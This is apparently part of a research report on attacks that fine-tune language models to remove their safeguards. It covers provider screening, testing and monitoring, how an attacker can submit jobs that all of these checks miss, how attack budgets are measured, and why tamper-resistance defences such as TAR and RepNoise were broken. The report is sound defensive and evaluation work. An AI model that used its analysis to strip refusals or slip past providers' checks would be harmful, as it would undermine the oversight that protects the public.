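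Screening can't be very strict, because nearly all customers are honest. If 100 of 100,000 jobs are malicious, a filter that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag 90 malicious jobs and 999 honest ones, so only about one flagged job in twelve is malicious. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) also found fundamental limits to defences that inspect training examples or answers one at a time.

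The provider then chooses how the training works and how much of it a customer can buy. Microsoft trains only LoRA adapters. According to documentation from December 2025, Google Cloud caps the adapter size for Gemini 2.5 Flash at 16 and the training set at 10 million text examples. Caps like these control costs, but they are far too loose to stop fine-tuning from removing a model's refusals. Researchers have produced emergent misalignment in open models with an adapter of rank 1.

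The size of a training file is a poor guide to its danger, so requiring a minimum number of examples doesn't help much. Microsoft rejects jobs with fewer than 10 examples and advises that 10 are too few to influence a model's responses noticeably. That is presumably true of ordinary tasks, but the 2023 attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo needed no more than 10.

When training ends, Microsoft tests the new model for harmful responses before the customer can deploy it. Customers can pause a job and use the unfinished model, but only after a safety evaluation. Microsoft and Google both let customers fine-tune an already fine-tuned model, and each round produces a new model that needs its own test. A provider should compare each new model with the original base model, because a series of small declines in safety could otherwise look acceptable at every step.

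The test questions should cover many topics and more than refusals, since fine-tuning can erode refusals unevenly or misalign a model that still refuses.

Once the model is in use, every request and reply goes through the provider. A filter on the replies has an advantage over refusal training because it is a separate model that the customer's training data doesn't change, but it still has to recognise harm from the text alone. Knowing who sent a request also helps. In November 2026 Google introduced a label that lets companies reselling Gemini attach an anonymous identifier to each of their users, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Google can then trace a violation to one person without acting against the reseller's whole project. However, the label is optional, and a reseller that is the attacker has no reason to use it honestly.

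Finally, the provider can withdraw the model. With LoRA, this can be as simple as deleting the adapter. OpenAI's list of retired models, *Deprecations*, set October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for all fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, the two OpenAI models whose safeguards researchers removed in 2023. That was a routine retirement, but it shows that a provider can withdraw every fine-tuned version of a model. The provider cannot withdraw text that a customer has already received.

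### Repairing the model during and after training

A provider can also change the training itself. The simplest change is to mix refusals into the customer's data, which helped only partly in the 2023 experiments.

Lisa, short for "lazy safety alignment", is a more careful version of the same idea from 2024. Instead of mixing the two kinds of data, it alternates between them, training for some steps on the customer's examples and then for some on the provider's safety examples. Simple alternation turned out to be unstable when the safety phases were short, because the weights drifted too far in each phase. Lisa therefore adds a penalty for distance. In each phase it minimises

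L(w) + (ρ/2) · ‖w − w₀‖²

where w stands for the weights being trained, L is the error on that phase's data, w₀ is the weights as the previous phase left them, and ρ sets how strongly the penalty holds them back. With ρ at zero, the method is plain alternation. A very large ρ would keep the model from learning the customer's task at all. On four test tasks, Lisa's developers reported a substantial gain in safety while the models kept their accuracy on the customer's task.

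The provider has to do the work of keeping customers' fine-tuned models safe. According to *Safety at One Shot* (2026), methods like Lisa need large, carefully selected safety datasets and a lot of computation. The paper proposes repairing a fine-tuned model with a single safety example instead. The savings would matter to a company that trains hundreds of thousands of models.

Antidote, from the same line of research, repairs the model after fine-tuning and leaves the training itself unchanged. The provider keeps a set of harmful questions and answers, estimates how much each weight contributes when the model processes them, and zeroes the small share of weights that contribute most. The developers wanted a repair that didn't depend on how the customer had trained, because they had found that earlier defences could fail when fine-tuning changed the model more forcefully. They reported that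 Antidote reduced harmful answers and largely preserved accuracy on the customer's task.

Deleting a few weights could plausibly work, since Jain and colleagues often recovered earlier abilities that way in their small models. But Antidote can find only the weights that matter for the harms in the provider's set. The main tests of both methods also mixed harmful examples into an ordinary task, which resembles a careless customer or a crude attack more than someone who knows about the defence and prepares for it.

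Li and colleagues tested attacks and defences from different stages of fine-tuning against each other. A defence applied at a single stage rarely held against attacks made at another, and how well it worked depended on the model's architecture and its earlier safety training. A provider therefore can't assume that published results for one model hold for its own. It can at least ensure that its chosen defence runs on every job, which is impossible once customers have the weights.

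### When the customer chooses the reward

So far the customer has supplied only data. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer also supplies a way of scoring answers. The model writes several answers to each of the customer's questions, the scoring rule gives each answer a number, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. According to Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models*, customers can define this scoring rule, or reward, with a written function, another language model as judge, or a custom method. Microsoft (2026) offers three models from the GPT-4.1 family as judges.

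Reinforcement fine-tuning weakens data screening. The same questions can teach a model to refuse or to comply, depending on which answers earn the reward, so a file of questions reveals much less about the job than a file of questions and answers. The provider also has to examine the scoring rule. This is fairly easy if the rule is written instructions for a judge that the provider runs, and harder if it is the customer's own code. But the provider's machines generate all the answers during training, so the provider can check what the highest-scoring ones have in common before finishing the job.

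Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, gives customers still more control with Tinker, a service it launched in October 2025. Customers write the training loop, the program that decides which examples to use, how to measure error, when to update the weights and when to sample answers. The company runs these steps on its hardware. A defence like Lisa is hard to impose here because the customer decides what each phase of training contains. Charnock and colleagues put the use of a custom measure of error in their "white-box" tier of access for outside testers, a level above fine-tuning on custom data.

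Tinker launched with open-weight models, and customers can download what they train. It therefore helps an attacker mainly by supplying hardware and engineering. That could still matter for the largest open models, which few people can train on their own machines. But once a customer downloads the trained weights, the provider can no longer keep any promise that depends on monitoring use or withdrawing access.

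### Do the checks multiply?

A provider might argue that no single check has to be excellent, because an attacker must get past all of them. Suppose data screening, testing of the finished model and monitoring of its answers each miss 10% of harmful jobs. If the failures are independent, the share that passes all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

Independence means that a job that passes one check is no more likely than any other to pass the next. Without that assumption, the calculation is

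P(all miss) = P(D) × P(T given D) × P(M given D and T)

where D, T and M stand for a miss by data screening, testing and monitoring. If the same 10% of jobs get past every check, the second and third terms are both 1 and the answer is 10%, a hundred times higher. The middle row below uses invented figures, a 50% miss rate for testing and 80% for monitoring among the jobs that have got that far.

| How the failures relate | Harmful jobs left after data screening | After testing | After monitoring |
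|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Partly shared | 10% | 5% | 4% |
| The same jobs pass everything | 10% | 10% | 10% |

If all three checks always miss the same kinds of harmful jobs, and those make up just 5% of the total, at least 5% of harmful jobs get through, however independent the checks' failures are on the other 95%. Such overlap is likely because the checks may share a classifier or work from the same list of harms, in which case a harm missing from the list passes all of them.

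Even the 10% miss rate understates the risk from attackers, because it is an average over the jobs the provider used for testing and attackers choose what to submit. Someone who has found a job that all three checks miss can submit that one, and for them the miss rate is close to 100%.

If each harmful job has a 0.1% chance of getting through, an attacker who can submit 1,000 independent jobs has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the provider bans an account after the first detection, the same attacker needs about 1,000 accounts on average, or about 10 if the failures overlap completely. Identity checks help by making each attempt harder, though they don't detect harmful jobs.

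A provider can measure how often its checks all miss the same harmful job. It would run a set of harmful test jobs through every check, letting each job continue even after one check catches it, and count how many pass them all. To show with 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of such jobs get through, it would need about 3,000 test jobs with none passing, and each job involves a training run. The result would apply only to jobs like those tested. To learn about attackers who adapt, the provider also needs testers who can see some of the results and try again within a stated budget.

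A promise to withdraw stripped models quickly may be easier to defend than a promise that nothing gets through. In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, an attempt counts as misuse only if it takes more than two weeks. If monitoring had a 20% chance of catching a stripped model on each day of use, the model would have a 0.8¹⁴, or about 4%, chance of lasting 14 days. The same doubt about independence applies here, because a customer whose requests look innocent on the first day may well look innocent on the fourteenth.

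The provider can promise with some confidence that it keeps the weights, sees every request and can switch a model off. To promise that attackers will succeed only at a given low rate, it needs to test its checks together and limit the number of attempts. It should also state whether that promise covers customers who supply only data or also those who choose the reward. The evidence doesn't support a promise that the model's refusals will survive whatever a customer uploads.

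### What companies offer now

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service, which customers can use without a negotiated agreement. On May 7, 2026, it notified developers and stopped accepting organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. Since July 2, only organisations that have used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days can create new jobs, and they will lose that ability on January 6, 2027. Models that customers have already trained will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models. On January 14, it will retire the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models still on its list. Customers will then have no OpenAI model left to retrain on, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).

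*OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes an email in which OpenAI explained the decision to developers. The company said that newer models follow instructions and formats much better, that prompting had become cheaper and faster, and that it was seeing "fewer use cases that require fine-tuning."

The withdrawal reduces access in practice, because a new attacker can no longer open an OpenAI account and fine-tune a model there. But several OpenAI models are also available through Microsoft, according to its May 2026 list.

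| Company | Models that customers can fine-tune | What customers can supply |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, for active existing customers until January 6, 2027 | Examples |
| Microsoft (May 2026) | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their smaller versions; o4-mini; GPT-5 with restricted access; four open-weight models | Examples; for some models, preferences between answers; for o4-mini and GPT-5, a reward |
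| Google (August to November 2026) | Gemini 3.8 Flash; Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Flash-Lite; Gemma 4 and other open models | Examples for 3.8 Flash and Gemma; a reward for 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Flash-Lite |
| Amazon (May 2026) | Anthropic's Claude, through the Bedrock platform | Examples |

In February, Microsoft extended training on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for current customers, according to an employee writing as davevoutila (2026) in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*. In May, it moved reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 from a private preview to "gated" general availability, which normally means that customers have to apply. Among these offers, this gating comes closest to customer vetting.

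Google is expanding access to fine-tuning, and made it generally available for Gemini 3.8 Flash on November 20, 2026. The notes for Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, released the same month, don't mention fine-tuning. Customers can also fine-tune open models on Google's platform, including the four sizes of Gemma 4 listed in Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*.

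Customers fine-tune Anthropic's models through Amazon Bedrock. Sawers reported in May 2026, without specifying a model, that Bedrock still offered managed fine-tuning of Claude. The model Amazon opened to fine-tuning in 2024 was Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest of its generation.

Most of the closed models that customers can fine-tune are older or smaller than the same companies' best models. This limits what an attacker can gain, and perhaps improves safety as much as any of the checks do. It also means that an attacker who could get a recent open-weight model and the hardware to train it would have little reason to send harmful examples to a company that screens them and keeps records.

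### Fine-tuning access for vetted evaluators

Outside evaluators have good reason to want the fine-tuning access that providers try to deny attackers. A model that refuses a dangerous task, or does it badly, may be capable of it after a little training. Charnock and colleagues argue that fine-tuning on custom data gives a more reliable upper limit on what a model can do. They consider it especially valuable for models that users can modify, such as GPT-4o on Microsoft's service.

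They ask for "unfiltered" fine-tuning, without the provider's screening of the data. An evaluator who trains with the filters off learns what an attacker would gain if the filters failed, but has to train with them on to learn how often they fail. A provider needs both results to make a bounded claim about its service, because a 1% failure rate may be tolerable for a model that can do little harm and unacceptable for one that can do a lot.

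The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define "appropriate". Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access. Fine-tuning on custom data starts at the middle level, which they suggest for releases with a significant jump in ability. A custom measure of error is available only at the highest level, which is for models whose abilities change so much that the decision to deploy depends on the evaluation.

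Such access also carries risks. An evaluator's training data and notes on weak points would help an attacker if they leaked, and a dishonest evaluator could misuse the model directly. Most of the remedies that Charnock and colleagues list are common in other industries: accounts that expire, access only to what the task requires, logs of who did what, and confidentiality agreements. The provider can also keep the weights on its own servers and let evaluators work through an interface, so it can still stop them.

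Researchers may find it harder to get enough time than to get permission. Preparing data, training, testing and trying again takes weeks, and under the code of practice at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025. OpenAI's withdrawal also removes the access that researchers used for the 2023 attacks on its models. To repeat those experiments on a newer OpenAI model, researchers will need to use Microsoft's platform, which has a limited choice of models, or make an arrangement with OpenAI.

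## How is an attacker's fine-tuning budget measured?

Providers can limit the size and number of a customer's fine-tuning jobs, but people who hold a model's weights set their own limits. Anyone testing an open-weight model therefore has to assume an attack budget and state it in some unit. Researchers use at least seven units, and each leaves out something important.

| Unit | What it counts | What it hides |
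|---|---|---|
| Examples | Items of training data | Their length and quality, how often the model sees each one, and what they cost to obtain |
| Steps | Updates to the weights | How much text goes into each update |
| Tokens | Words and word fragments in the training text | The size of the model, and whether repeats count |
| Floating-point operations (FLOPs) | Additions and multiplications | How well the hardware performs them, and how much memory the job needs |
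| GPU hours | Graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI training) multiplied by hours of use | The type of chip, and how many must run at once |
| Dollars | Spending, usually on rented GPUs | The date and source of the price, and often data and labour |
| Skill | The attacker's training and experience | Help from other people or from AI; there is no agreed scale |

Even a count of examples depends on whether repeats are included. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, trained models on 9,000 harmful examples three times each, so their attack used 9,000 examples, or 27,000 counting repeats. For tokens, they counted only those in the answers, because errors on the questions didn't affect the training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained on whole documents and counted all the text.

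FLOPs are the easiest unit to carry from one machine to another. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which describes a toolkit for testing attacks on language models, recommends tracking them alongside elapsed time and the number of queries for this reason. A common estimate for training is

C ≈ 6 · P · D

where C is the number of operations, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The model performs about two operations per parameter to process a token and about four more to work out how the weights should change. The estimate leaves out memory. At two bytes per parameter, a model the size of Kimi K3 takes up about 5.6 terabytes, so an attacker needs dozens of GPUs at once even for a very short attack.

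Skill affects whether an attacker can fine-tune a model at all more than how much fine-tuning they can do. O'Brien and colleagues note that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the computing power, code and expertise to run many more. AI agents can do a growing share of the engineering, so developers who claim a model is safe against unskilled attackers should specify which AI tools they assume the attackers have.

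### Why step counts don't compare

In each training step, the program takes a batch of examples, measures the model's error on them and adjusts the weights once. The amount of text in an attack is therefore

tokens = steps × examples per step × tokens per example

and a step count supplies only the first of these numbers. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, ran attacks of 500 steps, and so did Tamirisa and colleagues (2025) in tests of a defence called TAR. But the batches in the second set of attacks were up to 16 times as large. Łucki and colleagues (2024) ran six times as many steps and processed fewer examples than either.

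| Test | Steps | Examples per step | Examples processed, with repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Łucki and colleagues | 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 |
| Dahlgren and Muhamed | 500 | 8 | 4,000 |
| Zloczower and colleagues | 3,375 | 8 | 27,000 |
| Tamirisa and colleagues | 500 | 128 | 64,000 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 10,000 | 16 | 160,000 |

The figures for Łucki and Tamirisa come from a comparison by O'Brien and colleagues. It lists each paper's largest batch and longest run separately, so the totals for these two papers are upper limits.

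The length of the examples also matters. Dahlgren and Muhamed allowed up to 2,048 tokens per example, so their attack used at most 8.2 million tokens. If each example were a short question and answer totaling 200 tokens, the same 500 steps would use only 800,000 tokens.

Counting the examples processed isn't enough to measure a fine-tuning budget, because 128 examples in a single update don't change a model in the same way as 128 updates on one example each. Testers need to report the number of steps, the batch size and the length of the examples.

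They also need to state the run's planned length. Training programs often start with a warm-up, in which updates are tiny at first and gradually grow. Zloczower and colleagues' warm-up took the first 337 of their 3,375 steps. A copy of the model saved after 300 of those steps has probably changed less than it would have in an attack planned to last 300 steps, so using copies saved early in a long run to measure the effect of small budgets can make a safeguard look stronger than it is. The researchers list this as a limitation of their study.

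### The cost of searching

An attacker has to choose settings for a training run, such as how far each step moves the weights, and a poor choice can make the attack fail. Hossain and colleagues ran 40 trials for each pairing of a model with an attack. They used nine attacks, so the worst result they report for each model comes from about 360 runs. A tester who searched this way but counted only the most successful run would understate the budget by a factor of 40 for a single attack, or about 360 across all nine.

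An attacker who copies published settings that work pays for only one run, while one who has to search for settings also pays for the failed trials, although stopping the bad ones early saves money. A bounded claim therefore needs to specify whether its budget covers the search or assumes that the attacker already has working settings. The second assumption is safer for a popular open-weight model, because attackers can share settings as easily as they share stripped models.

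Luck also affects the outcome of a search. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports on 150 fine-tuned copies of two models. Harmfulness scores changed, often substantially, with the random seed (the number that determines the order of the data and other chance details) and with how much randomness was allowed in the model's answers. The best of 40 trials will therefore usually owe part of its score to luck in training or in scoring. Luck in training leaves the attacker with a model that really is more harmful. Testers can check for this by scoring the winning model again on new questions, because an advantage that came only from lucky scoring will disappear.

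### Resistance as a curve

A claim that a model "withstands 500 steps" covers only one attack length. An attacker who holds the weights can keep training past step 500 and has little reason to stop there. Zloczower and colleagues borrow a rule from earlier research on fooling image classifiers. In that research, Carlini and colleagues (2019) advised testers to plot an attack's success against its length and check that doubling the length doesn't increase success. Carlini and colleagues could think of few realistic attackers who could run 100 rounds but not 1,000.

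Zloczower and colleagues followed this advice, measuring harmfulness and general ability at 21 points in each attack. All 72 of their attacks on defended models left the model more harmful than it was at the start. Even a safeguard that lasted through their longest attack might fail under a longer one.

Resistance can be defined as the worst result an attacker can reach at each budget:

H(b) = the largest h(a) among attacks a with cost(a) ≤ b and u(a) ≥ (1 − ε) · u₀

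Here b is the budget, h(a) is the model's harmfulness after attack a, and u(a) is its usefulness afterwards. u₀ is its usefulness before the attack, and ε is the share of usefulness the attacker is willing to lose. A resistant model's curve stays low as b grows.

H cannot fall as the budget rises, because an attacker with more money can choose to spend less. But the curve from a single training run can fall. In one run by Zloczower and colleagues, harmfulness peaked at 0.363 on a scale from 0 to 1 and ended at 0.241. An attacker would keep the copy saved at the peak if it was still useful enough. No tester can try every attack, so a measured curve gives only a lower bound on H at each budget.

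The limit on lost usefulness is needed because fine-tuning can badly damage a model. Hossain and colleagues searched for the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B, a small Chinese model, without any such limit. One type of attack reduced its score on a general exam from 59% to 18%. An automated grader rated the resulting model very harmful, but a model that has lost most of its knowledge is unlikely to be much help with a weapon. Their main results therefore include only attacks that left the model with at least 90% of its original exam score.

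The choice of 10% is somewhat arbitrary. When Hossain and colleagues relaxed it to 20%, harmfulness rose further, especially for two of the smaller Qwen models. A general exam may also miss the ability the attacker cares about, since someone who wants help with chemistry may not mind if the model gets worse at history. But the exam score was a fair guide to other abilities. When it dropped by at least 10%, scores for following instructions, conversation, mathematics and coding also dropped by at least 10% in 79–89% of cases. Publishing the curve for two or three values of ε would show how much the results depend on this choice.

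### TamperTest's single score

Curves are hard to rank, so Dahlgren and Muhamed reduce each one to a number. S(t) is the model's safety after t steps, which they take to be the share of questions it gets wrong on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology. C(t) is its capability, the average share it gets right on three general exams. The tamper resistance integral is the area under their product over an attack of T steps:

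TRI = ∫₀ᵀ S(t) · C(t) dt

They estimate the area by testing the model every 100 steps. Their published scores range from 0.145 to 0.358, which is consistent with dividing the area by T to get the average of the product over the attack.

Multiplying the two quantities means that a model scores well only if it is both safe and capable. Measuring over the whole attack, rather than only before and after, also distinguishes a model that stays safe for 400 steps from a less resistant one that fails after 50, even if both end up in the same state.

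However, the integral doesn't show when a model fails. For example, two hypothetical models under a 500-step attack both have a safety of 0.8 until they fail and 0.4 afterwards.

| | Capability throughout | Fails at | Area before failure | Area after failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.75 | Step 100 | 100 × 0.60 = 60 | 400 × 0.30 = 120 | 180 |
| Model B | 0.50 | Step 400 | 400 × 0.40 = 160 | 100 × 0.20 = 20 | 180 |

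Both totals come to 0.36 when divided by 500. But an attacker who can run 200 steps defeats Model A's safeguards and not Model B's, and also ends up with the more capable model. Model A matches Model B's score only because the formula counts capability in a model's favor even after safety has failed, when that capability serves the attacker.

The formula does better at identifying a model that seems safe because it barely works. A Llama model with the TAR defence scored lowest (0.145 in the table of results, 0.161 in the text). Its average safety was 0.917, so it got only about 8% of the biology questions right. Random guessing among four options would get 25%, so the model was probably often failing to give a usable answer. Its average capability was 0.144, which lowered the product.

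Small differences in the score mean little. Each test used 100 questions, which gives a single measurement a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Halving the batch size changed one model's score by 0.022, while the best of the defended Llama models beat an undefended one by 0.005.

### One attack in every unit

The attack in *Deep Ignorance* is a good one to convert because O'Brien and colleagues published nearly all the figures. They tested whether models with 6.9 billion parameters could acquire biological knowledge that the researchers had kept out of the pretraining data.

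Each step used 16 sequences of up to 2,048 tokens:

16 × 2,048 = 32,768 tokens per step

Over 10,000 steps this would come to about 328 million tokens, but the paper reports 305 million, probably because some sequences were shorter than the maximum. The average across the 160,000 sequences would be about 1,900 tokens.

The attack took about 17 hours on two of Nvidia's H200 GPUs, or 34 GPU hours. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the rental price of an H200 at $6.88 an hour on November 28:

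34 × $6.88 ≈ $234

That is about 2.3 cents per step, so an attacker would pay $2.34 for the first 100 steps and about $232 for the other 9,900.

The price depends heavily on the date and the source. 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, reported a rate of $4.56 for the same chip on September 7, which would make the attack cost $155. Prices can also differ within a single week. In mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), customers were paying an average of $2.74 an hour for the older H100, while the median advertised price was $3.53. A budget in dollars therefore needs a date and a source, and including the GPU hours lets readers update it.

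Pretraining the same model took 550 billion tokens. The table compares the attack with pretraining in five units. Both FLOP counts are based on 8.32 operations per parameter per token, the rate O'Brien and colleagues measured in pretraining. That rate is higher than the usual six mainly because they repeated some calculations to save memory.

| Unit | Attack | Pretraining | Attack as a share of pretraining |
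|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 10,000 | 131,130 | 7.6% |
| Tokens | 305 million | 550 billion | 0.06% |
| FLOPs | 1.7 × 10¹⁹ | 3.1 × 10²² | 0.06% |
| GPU hours | 34 (H200) | 15,632 (H100) | 0.2% |
| Dollars, November 28 | $234 | $46,000 | 0.5% |

As a fraction of pretraining, the attack is more than a hundred times larger when measured in steps than in tokens, because each pretraining step covered about 4.2 million tokens, far more than an attack step. Its share of GPU hours is about four times its share of tokens, probably because the small job used its two chips less efficiently than the pretraining run used its 128. Its share of dollars is higher still because the attack's H200s cost more to rent than the pretraining chips.

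None of this includes the search for settings. Forty full-length trials would take 1,360 GPU hours, cost about $9,400, and process 12.2 billion tokens, or 2.2% of the pretraining total.

It also leaves out the training data, which could cost far more than the computing. O'Brien and colleagues used 24,453 biology papers that other researchers had already collected. Those researchers reported spending more than $200,000 on their datasets and tests, over 850 times the rental cost of the attack. An attacker who can download suitable data doesn't have to pay this. But the papers covered fairly harmless topics as stand-ins for dangerous ones, and dangerous material would probably be harder to collect. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that data may be the main obstacle for attackers, although nobody has measured how much an attack improves with better data.

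### How large a budget to assume

A fine-tuning budget of 305 million tokens is large compared with those in earlier tests, but some commentators think defenders should assume far more. One proposal is to assume at least $1 million if the concern is open-source developers pooling their efforts, and 1–10% of the cost of training the model from scratch if the concern is a state or a large terrorist group.

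For the *Deep Ignorance* model, 1–10% of the pretraining tokens would be 5.5 to 55 billion, 18 to 180 times as many as O'Brien and colleagues used in their attack. The $1 million budget is far too large for a model this small. At November prices, it would pay for pretraining the model more than 20 times, and an attacker with that much money could train a similar model without safeguards. Attackers have reason to pay for removing a safeguard only if that costs less than the alternatives, so no safeguard can raise their costs above the cost of training a comparable model.

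The two proposals agree for a model that cost $100 million to train, since 1% of that is $1 million. Published attacks on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters are a poor guide to the cost of attacking a model on that scale. A larger model needs more compute per token, but it may also need fewer tokens to learn the same thing. Multiplying the $234 by the ratio of model sizes would assume that the number of tokens stays the same, which nobody has established.

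A developer could report the curve for attackers with budgets of $200, $10,000 and $1 million, or up to the largest budget it can afford to test, and mark clearly where the measurements stop. That would be more useful than reporting a single budget chosen because the safeguard withstands it.

### What the harm scores miss

The other axis of the curve also has problems, because many tests of dangerous knowledge use multiple-choice questions, and a model can often guess the answer without knowing it. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scored 46% on a widely used set of biology questions with four options. When they showed three language models the options without the questions, all three chose correctly on 405 of the 1,273 items, or 32%.

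The shortcuts distort results considerably. O'Brien and colleagues' model trained on unfiltered data scored 73% on those 405 items and 43% on the rest. They dropped the guessable items and ran a second test in which the model never sees the options side by side. Both changes help, but the questions still cover background facts, and someone can know which virus a paper discusses without being able to grow it.

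Tests of refusal usually rely on an automated grader. Zloczower and colleagues and Hossain and colleagues both used StrongREJECT, which scores each answer from 0 to 1. The score is meant to reflect whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer is. StrongREJECT has agreed with human graders better than most alternatives, but a grader without the relevant knowledge, such as chemistry, can't detect errors in a convincing answer.

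Different graders also give different results. Hossain and colleagues compared how much tampering raised StrongREJECT scores with how much it raised scores on three other harm tests, and found correlations of 0.71, 0.66 and 0.54, where 1 would be perfect agreement. *AdversariaLLM* found that researchers use many graders, some with faulty software, and that small changes in a grader's instructions make results hard to compare across papers.

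A low harmfulness score can reflect incompetence as well as safety. Before any tampering, the base version of Mistral-7B scored 0.31 for harmfulness, while the version trained to follow instructions scored 0.64. After reading the answers, Hossain and colleagues concluded that the base model was probably just bad at following instructions. A plain refusal rate, such as the one Lermen and colleagues used, can overstate harmfulness because it counts useless answers as compliance.

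None of these scores measures the marginal risk of a release. Estimating that takes experts who can check the answers, or trials in which some people attempt a safe stand-in for the task with the model and others without it. Such trials are too slow and expensive to repeat at 21 points along a curve for every attack. A practical compromise is to use cheap scores to find the worst version of the model at each budget, then test only those versions with experts.

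## Do safeguards trained into the weights last within a stated budget?

Developers didn't design ordinary refusal training to survive fine-tuning, so the 2023 attacks don't show how durable safeguards could be if developers tried to make them last. Researchers have since proposed dozens of ways to make safeguards harder to remove. These methods matter most for open-weight models, because an attacker who has the weights can run the model without any other safeguard. The inventors have often reported that their methods withstand thousands of examples or steps of harmful fine-tuning, but independent testers have usually broken them with much less.

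### What a lasting safeguard has to do

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, set out four conditions for calling a model immunised:

- Resistance: the degree to which the safeguard prevents training towards harmful ends. This covers teaching the model a new harmful task as well as removing its existing safeguards.
- Stability: the model stays about as good as before on harmless tasks.
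- Generalisation: the resistance extends to harmful data that the developer didn't use to build the safeguard. In the harder version, the data comes from a different domain. For example, a developer might build the safeguard with samples of toxic text and face an attacker who trains on harmful questions and answers.
- Trainability: people can still fine-tune the model for harmless purposes in about as many steps as before. This condition is optional, because a model that nobody can fine-tune would still be protected from attackers.

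A developer can easily meet one condition by giving up another. Overwriting the weights with random numbers, for example, would give perfect resistance but leave the model useless. Giving up trainability is less drastic, but many people choose open-weight models so they can adapt them. Generalisation has proved especially difficult because attackers can use data and methods the developer never considered.

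### Self-destructing models

In 2023, Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues proposed "self-destructing models", meant to work normally as released but be a bad starting point for learning a harmful task. During training, the team simulated an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusted the weights to keep the attacker's error high. They worked with a BERT-style model, an older and smaller kind that fills gaps in text instead of writing answers.

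Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, found that on a larger model the same objective made the attacker's error rise sharply for only the first few steps. The error then fell again, so an attacker would only have had to keep training.

In *SDD* (self-degraded defence), Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) try to make the attack itself ruin the model. They train a model to respond to harmful questions with well-written answers to unrelated ones, so someone who asks how to bully a child online might get a short biography of J.K. Rowling. Harmful fine-tuning has to make these good answers less likely, and Chen and colleagues argue that this damages the model's ability to write good answers to anything, including harmful requests.

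In tests, a protected version of Llama-2-7b-Chat gave no answers with the worst harmfulness score, five, after fine-tuning on 10, 50 or 100 harmful examples. For the original model, between 50% and 80% of answers got that score. The protected model's average score was still between 1.6 and 2.6, where 1 is harmless, so the absence of fives makes the protection look stronger than it was. Its MMLU score fell from 47% to 29% after harmful fine-tuning but rose to 49% after harmless fine-tuning, as intended.

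The accompanying proof is also weaker than a guarantee. It treats a language model as a simple classifier that chooses among a fixed set of features, and it assumes that harmful fine-tuning moves the model along a straight line towards a nearly ideal harmful one. Under these assumptions, general ability falls in some circumstances, but the proof does not show that an attacker must face them.

### Representation noising

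RepNoise, short for representation noising, changes a model's representations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes from the text and passes to the next layer. In 2024, Rosati and other researchers trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to make its representations of harmful questions and answers look like random noise at every layer. They hoped to remove the harmful information so that fine-tuning would have little to recover.

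According to Qi, Wei and colleagues, the developers reported that the model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples. They limited this claim to attackers who only fine-tune and acknowledged that more aggressive training could break the safeguard.

### TAR and its simulated attacks

Tampering attack resistance (TAR), the method of Tamirisa and colleagues, runs simulated attacks inside the training loop. The developer first applies an ordinary safeguard, which doesn't need to be resistant. To restrict dangerous knowledge, for example, this step scrambles the model's representations of the subject, much as RepNoise does. Then comes a second stage of training, which looks for the weights θ that minimise

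λ_TR · E[ L_TR(attack(θ); D_TR) ] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ; D_retain)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | The weights that the developer will release |
| attack(θ) | The weights after a simulated attacker has fine-tuned them |
| E | The average over attacks drawn from a training set of attacks, A_train |
| D_TR | Text on the dangerous subject |
| L_TR | A penalty that is low if the attacked model is still safe on D_TR |
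| D_retain | Harmless text |
| L_retain | A penalty for predicting D_retain badly, or for changes in the model's internal activity on it |
| λ_TR, λ_retain | How much each part counts |

For dangerous knowledge, L_TR is lowest when the attacked model assigns equal probability to every possible next word. This choice fixed the problem with the earlier objective. By the end of training, it thwarted the simulated attacker throughout the attacker's run, not just in its first few steps.

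In each of 750 rounds, TAR copies the model, attacks the copies with 64 steps of training, measures how safe they still are and adjusts the original weights θ to improve the result. Calculating exactly how the attacked weights depend on θ may not be feasible, so TAR treats each attack as a fixed shift added to θ, even though changing θ would also change the shift.

The formula averages only over the attacks in A_train, so TAR resists an attack outside that set only if it happens to resemble one of the simulated attacks. Even an attack inside the set may count for little. If A_train contained 100 equally likely attacks and one of them defeated the safeguard completely, that attack would get only 1% of the weight in the average, even though a real attacker would use it every time.

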